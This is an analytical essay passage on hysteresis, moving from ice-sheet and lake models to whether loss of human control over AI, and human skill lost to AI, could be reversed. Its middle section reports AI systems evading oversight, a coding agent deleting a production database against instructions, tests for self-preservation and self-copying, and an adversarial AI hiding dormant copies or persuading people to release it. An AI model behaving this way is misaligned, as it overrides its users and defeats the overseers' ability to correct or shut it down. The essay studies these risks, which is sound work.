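Here P is how far the driver goes past the threshold at its peak, D is how far below the threshold it finally settles, and t is the time it spends above the threshold. The response time τ is how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance once the driver has settled. Suppose the threshold is 2 °C and the temperature eventually settles at 1.5 °C. If it peaks at 2.5 °C, it can safely stay above the threshold for up to 4τ. A peak of 4 °C overshoots the threshold by four times as much, which halves the safe time to 2τ.

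A high, short peak in warming can therefore do less damage than a low, long one. Ritchie and colleagues used a simple model of an ice cap with a threshold of 2 °C. When warming peaked at 5 °C and settled at 1.5 °C after 120 years, the ice survived. When it peaked at 3.5 °C and took 350 years to settle, all the ice melted. They chose the thresholds in advance, and most of their models have a single equation with a single response time. The rule shows what determines how long warming can stay above the threshold without the ice being lost, but estimating that time for a real ice sheet requires more detailed work.

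In *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023) used two detailed ice-sheet models. Without later cooling, the main collapse came at about 1.7 °C of global warming in one model and 2.3 °C in the other. They then simulated warming until 2100, cooling over the next century, and a constant temperature for 100,000 years. If global warming was down to 1.5 °C by 2200, the long-term ice loss raised sea level by less than 1 metre, however high the peak temperature had been. The loss depended on the temperature in 2200 because the ice had hardly begun to respond by then.

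In simulations by Bochow and colleagues, Greenland lost much more ice when the climate cooled more slowly. When global warming fell back to 0.5 °C within 500 years, the melting raised the sea by at most about half a metre before the ice sheet recovered. When the cooling took 1,000 years, the rise stayed below 1.25 metres. When it took 5,000 to 10,000 years, the whole ice sheet could melt before growing back, which would raise the sea by 7 metres for thousands of years.

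At 0.5 °C of warming, the ice eventually grew back in both models even after a complete loss, though this took a very long time. At higher temperatures the models disagree. In one, ice that had completely melted did not return unless the summer temperature over Greenland fell more than about half a degree below the collapse threshold. In the other, the ice sheet always reached the same final volume as it would have without an overshoot. The evidence that Greenland's ice can survive a few centuries above its threshold is therefore better than the evidence about what happens if it collapses.

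A single time limit for an ice sheet can also mislead, because some parts respond faster than others. In these simulations, Greenland as a whole can withstand centuries above its threshold, but 55 years of extreme heat started centuries-long retreats in Antarctica. Recovery also requires the driver to fall below the threshold, not just return to it, because by then the system has already moved towards collapse and has no tendency to recover at the threshold itself.

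Ritchie and colleagues add that high temperature peaks are safe only if cooling is very fast, which may not be possible with available technology. The point of no return therefore depends partly on how quickly people can bring the driver down, and it comes earlier if they can do so only slowly.

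## What it would mean for loss of control to show hysteresis

Losing control of AI might take away people's power to use less of it, whereas polluting a lake does not take away anyone's power to stop. This makes it harder to state the question of whether cutting back would restore control than it was to state the same question for phosphorus or warming. Researchers also disagree about what "loss of control" means, and some of their definitions already imply an answer to that question.

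### Definitions that contain the answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits loss of control to cases in which recovery is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition required only that there be no clear path back, as the Singapore Consensus does, so it was unclear whether a case would count if recovery was possible but extremely costly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly requires that the operator no longer be able to prevent or limit unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state.

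Under definitions like these, loss of control is hard to reverse by definition. Suppose AI systems escaped their operators' control a hundred times and the operators easily regained it in 99 cases. Those 99 would not count as loss of control, and anyone who studied the remaining case would conclude that loss of control is always hard to reverse.

A loss of control can meet this definition without showing hysteresis. Recovery could be extremely costly because it takes a very long time, because it needs a much deeper cut in AI use, or because it needs something other than a cut. "Impossible" covers both human extinction and a change that a cut in AI use alone fails to undo. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) reasonably adopts the definition to limit his emergency plan to catastrophes, but it is the wrong definition for finding out whether control comes back.

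The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without mentioning recovery. It lists difficulty of reversal separately, as one of six characteristics that can contribute to a risk being systemic. Because the description of loss of control doesn't include irreversibility, evidence could show how often a loss of control in the Code's sense is extremely costly or impossible to reverse.

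Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, describe an AI coding system that wiped an entire production database after its users had told it not to change anything. They argue that the Code's definition could cover such a case, because nobody could reliably direct the system, but that the *International AI Safety Report*'s could not, because regaining control was simple.

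### Degrees of loss, and whose control it is

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for descriptions of how control might be lost and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They rate the scenarios by severity (how many people are harmed, and how badly) and persistence, and distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* does less than about $1.4 billion of damage and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

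Stix and colleagues use "persistence" to mean how hard it is to stop the harm from going further. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall, and they specifically exclude standing the fallen ones up again. An event could therefore score low on persistence and still leave damage that nobody can repair, so persistence is not the quantity a test for hysteresis needs.

Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used each scenario's economic cost for both axes of their chart. All 12 scenarios must therefore lie on a diagonal, where the costliest events are also the most persistent. Stix and colleagues think this is roughly right for these scenarios, though not for every event. But the chart can't show a minor loss of control that lasts, or a disastrous one that people soon reverse, and we would learn most about recovery from those cases.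 Extinction is an absorbing state, since nobody would be left to recover. Bounded loss of control could be a lag, hysteresis or a change that needs a different remedy.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals, ones whose outcome is not already certain, and then reliably achieve them. In the paper's example, a farmer with a great harvest stays hungry if he can't cook. On this view, enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI system gains it.

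Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to someone and exists at some level, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a hospital that could not follow or correct its AI scheduling system's choices, but could still replace the system, would have lost control of its timetable but not of its operations. One group of people may also have control in a situation where another group does not.

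They also list what control depends on: the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and parts of the organisation that don't work against one another. These could recover separately. For example, reducing AI use might immediately make it easier for people to see what is going on, but leave them without the capacity to do anything about it. Whether loss of control is reversible therefore depends on whose control is meant and over what.

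### Choosing a state and a driver

| Whose control | State | Driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A professional's, over a task | How well the professional does the task without AI | Share of the task that AI does |
| An organisation's, over its work | How much of the work it could continue without AI | Share of the work that runs through AI |
| A developer's, over a model | Share of the running copies that the developer can change or shut down | What the developer lets the model reach and do |
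| A society's, over AI in general | Whether it can decide to use AI differently and carry out the decision | Amount and capability of AI in use |

Better candidates than these may exist. People choose the drivers, at least initially. The 2026 report names three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the risk: how critical the setting is (a power grid, say), what resources the system can access, and what actions it has permission to take.

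That report concentrates on *active* loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight, and distinguishes it from *passive* loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really make decisions. Passive loss fits the lake comparison more closely because the amount of AI in use drives it. Active loss may depend much more on the capability and goals of a few systems than on how many people use AI.

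Measuring the state is difficult in either case. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a scale of warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, where the means of control have broken down and corrections no longer work. The levels in between rise as worrying behaviour appears first in laboratories, then in isolated incidents, and then in widespread ones. If someone recorded the level while AI use rose and then fell, the readings might trace a loop. They would need to be based on incidents per use, because halving the number of systems should reduce incidents even if people's control over each system is no better.

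### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that people could not get control back by using less AI, or in any other way, needs four premises:

1. At the same level of AI use, feedbacks can keep people in control or keep them out of it.
2. After losing control, people can still reduce AI use.
3. What sustains the loss does not need AI use to stay high.
4. No other affordable intervention restores control.

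Several weaker conclusions need only some of these, and one needs the second premise to be false.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| Returning to the old level of AI use would not restore control | Both conditions are stable at that level. For anyone to find out by trying, people must also be able to cut back |
| No reduction would restore control, even to zero | As above, and the loss sustains itself with little or no AI in use |
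| People can cut back, but neither that nor anything else would restore control | All four premises |
| People stay without control because they can't cut back | People have lost the power to reduce AI use, and nothing else they can afford restores control |

Loss of control would show hysteresis if returning AI use to its old level did not restore control. If even ending AI use did not restore it, the loss could not be reversed by changing AI use alone. The last conclusion doesn't require two stable states at a fixed level of AI use, and it would hold even if cutting back were a perfect remedy.

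Feedbacks that would satisfy the first premise are easy to describe. People who check an AI system's work carefully find its mistakes, so they stay wary and in practice, while people who check carelessly find few mistakes, trust the system more, hand over more work and get worse at checking. But, as with lakes, such a feedback may be too weak to create a second stable state. People who hand over twice as much work might lose four times as much control, then regain all of it when they take the work back. The feedback between plants and clear water was just as plausible, yet Davidson and colleagues found no sign of two groups among 902 shallow lakes.

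The evidence on active loss of control is about whether it could begin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies that tested AI systems for eight properties, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The systems dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ratings may understate what newer ones can do. Uuk and colleagues say that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is only unpredictable. That is reasonable, but their review does not test how control is regained, and it leaves out passive loss.

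The second premise, that people can still cut back, is supported by AI's dependence on physical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Whoever can switch these off can reduce AI use. But switching them off might do so much harm that people wouldn't choose it. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply chain catastrophe, and that losing power could directly affect life support for billions of people. People might also be unable to agree to switch them off, which he gives as one example of how control could be lost by accident.

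Gruetzemacher also gives the best objection to the idea that a loss of control could sustain itself. He divides cases into adversarial ones, where an AI system intentionally works against human control, and accidental ones, which he says involve "dynamics that cease when systemic coupling is broken". If automated systems are reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, an automatic cut-out like a stock-exchange trading halt ends the episode. That seems right for fast interactions, but he also counts overdependence and lost survival skills as accidental, and disconnecting the systems would not restore those skills. His accidental category is therefore too broad for this objection to rule out hysteresis.

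There is a simpler objection to the same premise. If no AI system is running anywhere, there is no AI system that people are failing to direct, so in the Code's sense switching everything off always works. What might not come back is control as Chin and colleagues define it, for example the ability to keep a country fed without the systems that used to organise its deliveries. The premise is therefore false for control over AI and may be true for control over everything else. (Copies that keep running after a developer has withdrawn a system are a different problem, because AI use has not then fallen to zero.)

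Natural systems give some reason to think other remedies might exist. People released captive oryx and caught bream, and they can also retrain staff or rebuild an office that works without AI. Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can turn an impossible recovery into an extremely costly one, and he suggests hardware that runs autonomous systems only with cryptographic authorisation and physical shutdown controls for energy supplies. In the lake equation, these measures would change b instead of a. But people would have to install them before they were needed, and no one may be willing to attempt an "extremely costly" recovery.

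Unlike bream in a lake, an adversarial AI system could also adapt to the remedy. Gruetzemacher suggests that it might leave dormant copies on scattered devices or persuade people to let it go. He therefore insists that people eliminate the threat before relaxing emergency measures, since otherwise they would return to where they started.

### When the remedy works but nobody can apply it

Control could stay lost because cutting back would not work, or because people could no longer cut back. These two reasons are easy to confuse, but the lake equation can show how different they are.

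Take a lake with b = 0.78, which is high enough for the lake to follow the same curve back. Suppose that a town on its shore pays for its sewage works with money from anglers and bathers. As the water gets murkier, fewer visitors come, the town spends less on treatment and more phosphorus flows in. Let the extra input be half the recycling term:

a = a₀ + 0.5x²/(1 + x²)

Here a₀ is the input when the sewage works has all the money it needs. The equation for the lake becomes

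dx/dt = a₀ − 0.78x + 1.5x²/(1 + x²)

Dividing the right-hand side by 1.5 gives the expression for the lake with b = 0.52 and a₀/1.5 in place of a. The lake and town together therefore have two stable states, although the lake alone has one. At a₀ = 0.075, the water can settle at x = 0.126 (clear) or x = 1.314 (murky). The murky lake receives almost five times as much phosphorus as the clear one, 0.392 against 0.083.

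The town can't afford to cut the input to its old level while the lake is murky. If the national government took over the sewage works and brought the input back to 0.083, the lake would clear without a deeper cut. Once the visitors returned, the town could pay for the works again.

Control over AI could be like this. Companies that have dismissed the staff who used to do the work may be unable to stop using AI, even if stopping would restore their control within a month. Kulveit and colleagues, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, describe a similar problem for whole societies, in which economies, cultures and states gradually stop serving human preferences and people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. People might then know exactly which systems they wanted to switch off but be unable to do so.

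Someone outside the lake can pay for the sewage works. Likewise, an outside regulator can order a hospital or company to keep a manual system, or a government can pay for one. But no one is outside humanity as a whole, so the power to reduce AI use becomes part of the system's state. The amount of AI in use then no longer counts as a driver under the test that Beisner and colleagues applied to fishing boats. We would have to choose another driver, perhaps the price of computing or the pressure of competition, and ask the question about hysteresis again.

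The two claims also call for different preparations. If cutting back on AI would not restore control, it makes sense to keep whatever could, such as trained people or a working alternative. If people might become unable to cut back, they need to protect their power to do so while they have it, for instance through laws that don't depend on the goodwill of those who profit from AI. Testing the first claim means reducing AI use somewhere and watching what happens, while testing the second means studying how people make decisions and who can block those decisions.

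### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that the important date comes before any AI system holds political power. He calls it the *point of no return*, the day when people working to make AI safer "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says similarly that the effects of climate change come long after the last chance to prevent them.

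Kokotajlo gives three examples. In one, a developer has safely contained a very capable AI system, but nobody knows how to make such systems pursue the right goals, and rival developers will soon release their own, before anyone can convince them not to. In another, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development or keeping them out of powerful positions. In the third, AI-driven persuasion has made public debate so partisan that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

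In all three of Kokotajlo's examples, those who want to stop can't get others to stop. He doesn't suggest that slowing down would fail if governments and developers agreed to it. His examples therefore support the claim that people could no longer cut back, but they don't show whether cutting back would work.

Critics have objected that people lose influence over the future continuously, not on any single day. They add that a point of no return exists only relative to what someone can do. Kokotajlo accepts part of this in the essay itself, where he says that control may be lost gradually over several years and that the process may already have begun.

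The objection is largely right, even for a system with thresholds. After the lake with b = 0.52 has turned murky, a manager who can't reduce the input can still try to clear it by removing phosphorus from the water a single time. The share the manager needs to remove rises steadily with the input, from 8% at an input of 0.02 to 72% at 0.07. A manager who can remove at most half the phosphorus passes the point of no return at an input between 0.03 and 0.05. One who can remove 80% passes it only at the collapse threshold, 0.0735, above which no single removal keeps the lake clear for long.

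So the lake has a different point of no return for each manager, plus an input level above which all of them fail. A date for AI's point of no return would also need to specify who is acting and what they can do. Kokotajlo means the influence of people trying to reduce the risk, but they are a small group, and others may keep powers that this group has lost. In his example of political opposition, the governments that refuse to slow AI development could still slow it if they changed their minds. Those trying to reduce the risk would have lost their influence, but human control in the Code's sense might still be intact.

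## Whether lost human skill returns when AI is removed

People who hand a task to AI get less practice at it. If their skill fades, they may be unable to take the task back or notice when the AI does it badly. The state here is how well people do the task without AI, and the driver is the share of the task that AI does. Two mathematical modelling studies from 2026 conclude that skill may stay lost after the AI is removed. One relies on an assumption that nobody has measured. The other's equations contradict its conclusion, because in them skill always returns when people stop delegating.

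### A threshold for lost capacity

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability of a worker, firm or research team to handle unfamiliar problems. People keep up this *adaptive capacity* by exploring, which means diagnosing problems themselves, trying alternatives and correcting their own mistakes. An AI system that supplies the answer leaves them less of this to do. Capacity, z, runs from 0 to 1 and changes at the rate

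dz/dt = ηs·zᵞ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here s is the amount of exploratory activity, also from 0 to 1. The first term is the capacity this activity builds, and the second is the capacity that fades for lack of it. In the worked example, η = 4, ρ = 1 and γ = 2. Activity is 0.85 without AI and falls to 0.25 at maximum AI use.

Capacity holds steady where the two terms are equal. With γ = 2, and leaving aside z = 0, that happens where

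z(1 − z) = ρ(1 − s)/(ηs)

With activity at 0.85, the right-hand side is 0.044 and the solutions are z = 0.954 and z = 0.046. The higher solution is the healthy state, and the lower one separates it from a second stable state at zero. As AI use rises, the right-hand side grows and the two solutions move towards each other. They meet at z = 0.5 when activity falls to 0.50, because the right-hand side then reaches 0.25, the maximum of the left-hand side. Below that level of activity, the solutions disappear, as they do past the fold in the lake equation, and capacity declines towards zero.

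If people then stop using AI, activity returns to 0.85 and the healthy state exists again. Capacity recovers to that state unless it has already fallen below 0.046, in which case it keeps falling. Removing the AI therefore fails to restore capacity only after people have lost about 95% of what they started with.

At maximum AI use, capacity takes 5.1 time units to fall from 0.954 to 0.046. One unit is the time in which people who did no exploring would lose 63% of their capacity. If one unit were ten years, AI use would have to stay at its maximum for about half a century to cause that fall. Battu describes the numbers as illustrations, not calibrated estimates, so they can't be used to predict how quickly any real profession would lose its skill.

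Capacity just above the dividing line recovers, but slowly. It takes 10.6 time units to reach one half from 0.06, compared with 1.1 from 0.25.

AI use can't go below zero, so reducing it can't by itself reverse a loss that takes capacity below 0.046. Other remedies still work, and Battu suggests apprenticeships, retraining and protected time for practice. If people explored more than they did before AI arrived, with activity at 0.95, the dividing line would drop to 0.013. With activity at 1, there would be no dividing line because nothing would fade.

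Battu also explains why people might not notice the loss. Familiar work may go on as well as ever, because capacity matters most when an organisation has to abandon a familiar routine for a very different one. The chance of managing this is roughly proportional to exp(−c/z), where z is capacity and c is larger for harder changes. With c = 4, halving capacity from 0.8 to 0.4 makes the change about 150 times less likely at any given moment.

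### How much depends on one exponent

The exponent γ sets how much harder rebuilding gets when little capacity is left. At low levels, halving z halves what the same activity adds if γ = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2. Battu assumes that γ is above 1, arguing that rebuilding a weak capability takes mentors, routines, institutional memory and some existing competence. That is plausible, but Battu does not measure γ, and changing it alone changes the answer a great deal.

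| γ | Activity below which the healthy state disappears | Capacity below which removing AI fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

With γ = 1, any capacity above zero regrows to about 0.956 after the AI is removed. Even at maximum AI use, capacity would settle at 0.25 instead of collapsing. With γ = 1.5, there is a threshold below which capacity does not recover, but people would have to lose 99.8% of their capacity to cross it. For the threshold to be at a level that a real organisation might plausibly reach, γ must be 2 or more.

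Researchers could estimate γ by taking AI away from people who have lost different amounts of skill, giving them all the same practice and comparing how fast they improve. If people who have kept a tenth of their skill improve by about the same percentage each month as people who have kept a fifth, γ is close to 1 and there is no threshold to worry about.

### A trap made of choices

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a stronger claim. They write that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. Their first equation gives the rate of change of human skill, H:

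dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here D is the share of tasks that people delegate, α is the speed of learning (0.05 in the simulations) and β is the speed of forgetting (0.03 in the simulations). The number ε, set at 0.01, lets people learn from scratch.

Removing the AI sets D to zero, which eliminates the forgetting term. The rate becomes α(H + ε)(1 − H), which is positive whenever H is below 1, so skill always returns. Starting from zero, it reaches half its maximum after about 4.6/α, or 92 time units, and 90% after 135. In the terms used for lakes, this is a lag and not hysteresis. A complete beginner would take exactly as long, so calling recovery at this speed impossible would imply that nobody could have learned the skill in the first place.

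Park and colleagues give two recovery times that differ by a factor of more than 25. In their supplement, regaining half of full skill takes about 2,000 time units. That number equals 1/(αε), which ignores that learning speeds up as skill grows. In their main text, recovery takes 77.8 units, which is almost exactly what the equation gives for someone who starts with 1% of full skill and recovers to half.

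The claim about centuries doesn't follow from the equation either. If one time unit is a month, ten years of complete delegation reduce full skill to about 3%, and nine years without AI bring it back to 90%. With the same rates per unit, recovery to 90% after ten years of delegation takes at most 25 years, whatever the unit.

The trap in the model comes from a second equation, which describes how people choose to delegate:

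dD/dt = D(1 − D)[g(K − H) + δD]

K is the capability of the AI on the same scale as H, g is how strongly people respond to the gap between K and H, and δ is the pressure to do what everyone else does. (The paper writes γ for g, but this γ is unrelated to Battu's exponent.) People with little skill left delegate nearly everything, so they get no practice and stay unskilled. Making the AI worse does not stop them delegating, because it is still better than they are. Even at K = 0, they would keep delegating to a useless system because everyone else did, which is a weakness of the equation.

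So making AI less capable never restores skill in this model, but using it less does. For any fixed level of delegation, the first equation has exactly one stable level of skill. With the simulation's values, skill settles at 0.41 if people delegate half their tasks and at 0.02 if they delegate 70%, and it recovers along the same curve when delegation falls. The case resembles the lake whose town cannot afford its sewage works. People stay unskilled because they don't reduce their delegation, and a rule that made them do so would restore their skill.

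### The threshold at 0.85

Park and colleagues report that human skill collapses when the AI's capability, K, passes about 0.85, where 1 means that the AI matches a human expert. But in their equations, the skilled state stays stable until K reaches 1. They got the lower figure by simulating 100 people over 200 steps with random variation, 50 times for each value of K. Average skill at the end was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90.

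Everyone in these simulations began with skill near 0.8 and delegation near 0.1. The threshold is therefore the capability at which a group with those starting values usually becomes dependent, and a group that began with more skill might take longer to do so. Park and colleagues compare the effect to noise-induced tipping in ecosystems.

The paper estimates K for real systems by dividing AI scores by human scores on four tests, which cover knowledge, coding, medicine and law. This gives a K of 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and higher values for every later model listed. The paper treats these values as upper limits, since a system can do better on an exam than at the job.

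The main test of the model uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school assessment, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores, but much of that variation is probably the lasting difference between countries such as Finland and Indonesia. The test uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, so it does not involve AI. The fit also uses only the first equation, which has no threshold at a fixed level of delegation, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence for one.

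The fitted learning rate, 0.013, is also odd. It can't be how fast pupils learn mathematics, because if it is a yearly rate, a beginner would need about 350 years to get halfway to full skill.

Park and colleagues also fit the forgetting rate to studies of students, doctors, pilots and people who navigate by GPS. In each case they adjust one rate to reproduce one observed decline, so they could have fitted any decline. They say the evidence supports their rates of decay but not yet the threshold or the second stable state.

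In their simulations with K at 0.9, making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. The simulated people were skilled at the start, so this suggests that compulsory practice helps preserve a skill, but it doesn't show whether practice restores one that has been lost.

### Doctors and students without their AI

The most direct evidence that AI use erodes skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for growths in the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres to measure how often 19 experienced doctors, working without AI, found adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

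*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the colonoscopy study was not randomised, so a change of season or a different mix of patients could explain the fall. The review found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill through AI. The Hospitalist reports that every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the fall was larger in centres with higher rates at the start. The researchers found this surprising, but unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway, so part of the pattern may be chance.

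The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, so the study could not show whether their skill would return once AI was removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

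| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were between 24% lower and 12% higher after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31%. If the two measures are comparable, the Norwegian result makes a lasting loss as large as Poland's unlikely. The experienced doctors' polyp detection rate could still have fallen from 28% to about 23%.

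This is encouraging, but it does not show recovery. The doctors had AI throughout the middle phase, so nobody knows whether their unaided skill had fallen by then. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it and may hardly have relied on it. The less experienced ones were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

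Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the AI is removed. That would reconcile the two studies, but they would also be consistent if the Polish result were partly due to season or chance. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline even while AI was in use.

In education, the evidence comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025). As Park and colleagues describe it, students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower than a control group on exams taken without it. Another group, whose version gave hints instead of answers, showed no such decline. The students with unrestricted use may have learned less than the control group rather than lost skill they already had.

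Park and colleagues write that students in the hint group "recovered fully", although by their own account that group had not declined. They also write that students who delegated completely had persistent deficits, but they report no later exam that could show whether those deficits lasted.

| Study | Unaided skill before AI | Unaided skill while AI was in use | Unaided skill after AI was removed |
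| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Measured | Measured | Not measured |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Measured | Not measured | Measured |
| Bastani and colleagues | Control group instead | Measured | No later test reported |

To observe a loss and a recovery, researchers would have to fill all three columns for the same people and repeat the last measurement several times. Battu proposes a more elaborate experiment that brings groups to the same final level of AI use by different routes and then retrains some of them. If the groups with heavier past use did worse and retraining closed the gap, Battu would count this as support for hysteresis. But a lag in recovery would produce both results too, since retraining also speeds up a recovery already under way. If skill in the group that got no retraining levelled off well below its old level and stayed there, that would be much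 better evidence of a second stable state.

### An office that lost its software

We have to go back before current AI to find a case in which people lost automation they had depended on for years. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 staff. For more than ten years, specialised software had calculated how the firm's clients should spread the cost of equipment and other assets over time, and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general accounting system that left most of this work to the accountants.

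The accountants had trusted the old software so completely that they did not know everything it did, so they couldn't tell the managers what the new system needed. One necessary step went undone for two years, until someone noticed that figures in the balance sheet did not match. One accountant had forgotten how to do the work by hand, and another had never learned because she started after the software arrived.

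They learned it by reading the regulations, copying the old software's tax form into a spreadsheet and comparing their results with the software's past output. They also solved problems together and wrote manuals for new staff. The firm sent them on courses and paid the old software's vendor for advice on the hardest cases. Their manager disliked the decision to drop the software but thought the team's competence had grown since.

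This evidence comes only from interviews, held about two years after the change, with the three people who had used both systems, and nobody tested their skill. Still, this is the only one of these cases in which people clearly lost the ability to do a job and then regained at least some of it.

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, cites the Finnish firm to support the argument that removing a system does not restore the human capacity it displaced. Frimpong is right that the capacity did not return by itself, but the accountants rebuilt much of it with help, so the case is closer to a lake that needs its bream removed to recover than to an extinct species. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of skill. Frimpong also discusses an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon dropped because it was biased against women, but notes that no verified account shows how the tool affected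 recruiters' judgement afterwards.

### Relearning, and who is left to teach

People relearn a skill faster than they learned it the first time. Memory researchers have known this since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work in the 1880s. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) expect the same for skills lost through AI, though their paper, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, is theoretical and presents no new data.

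Neither model accounts for people relearning a lost skill faster than they first learned it. In both, the speed of learning depends only on present skill, so a surgeon who is badly out of practice improves no faster than a novice at the same level. Both models therefore probably overestimate how long individuals take to recover, and Battu's may put the dividing line too high for them.

Margondai and colleagues locate the harm in the delay before skill returns. A pilot who needs a month's practice to regain a skill cannot use it in an emergency that lasts ten minutes. They add that restoring someone's role as the decision-maker is quick, while restoring the competence behind it takes sustained practice, so people could feel in control before they were able to do the job. They also predict that people may come to prefer dependence. If so, skill would stay lost even if relearning were fast,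 because people would not want it back.

Faster relearning only helps people who once had the skill. Suppose a profession stops teaching a skill, and its members are evenly spread in age and work for 40 years. After ten years, a quarter of those who learned the skill have retired, and after twenty, half have. As they retire, more of the people who would have to take the work back would be learning it for the first time, like the second Finnish accountant.

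Battu's threshold makes more sense for a profession than for an individual. With γ = 2, every beginner starts below the threshold of 0.046 and would slide back to zero if left alone. Real beginners learn because someone teaches them, which in the model is an outside push that lifts them over the threshold. A profession that is out of practice can still give its recruits that push if it has teachers. If its last teachers have gone, recruits will have nobody to show them how to do the work, even though removing the AI gives them plenty of it to practise on.

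In some of Park and colleagues' simulations, 2% of the people leave at each step and newcomers arrive with the group's average skill, so each decline lowers the starting skill of the next recruits. When newcomers arrive with a fixed skill of 0.5 instead, the group still becomes dependent, but more slowly. In this model, outside education therefore delays the loss of skill but doesn't prevent it as long as people keep delegating.

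Newcomers can still learn while using AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so individual differences could explain the result. But it is consistent with the results for the Norwegian trainees, whose detection rate was no lower after the AI was removed, and for the students who got hints instead of answers.

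An AI system might replace some of the missing teachers if people kept it for training but stopped using it for the work itself. A hospital that wanted its doctors to manage without AI could do this, but it would not be possible after a general shutdown, because the AI used for training would be shut down too.

Written instructions survive a shutdown, but they hold only part of a skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish knowing what a procedure is for from knowing how to carry it out, which is hard to put into words. The Finnish accountants could buy this practical knowledge from the vendor's consultants. A profession could get it from retired members, much as conservationists got oryx from zoos, but the knowledge will be lost if those members don't train successors in time.

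Even then, the loss may not be permanent. People first worked out how to do these jobs without a teacher, and they could do so again from manuals, old records and trial and error. The evidence doesn't show how long that would take, and the speed at which people relearn skills they once had would no longer be a guide.

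## When going back costs more than carrying on

Switching back from AI costs money, and the savings may not cover it. An organisation may therefore be unable to give up AI even if its staff have kept all their old skills and the AI does not resist shutdown. Economists worked out how this kind of hysteresis arises in firms deciding whether to enter or leave a market.

### Two prices for one decision

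Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considers a firm that can pay to enter a market and later leave. The entry payment is a *sunk cost*, meaning the firm does not get it back when it leaves. The price of the firm's product fluctuates randomly.

Suppose the firm sells one unit a year, which costs 1 to make. Entering the market costs 4, leaving is free and the interest rate is 2.5%. If the price never changed, the firm would enter at any price above 1.10, which covers the running cost and interest on the entry cost. A firm already in the market would leave at any price below 1. If the price instead varies by about 10% in a typical year, with no trend, Dixit's equations give an entry price of 1.47 and an exit price of 0.77.

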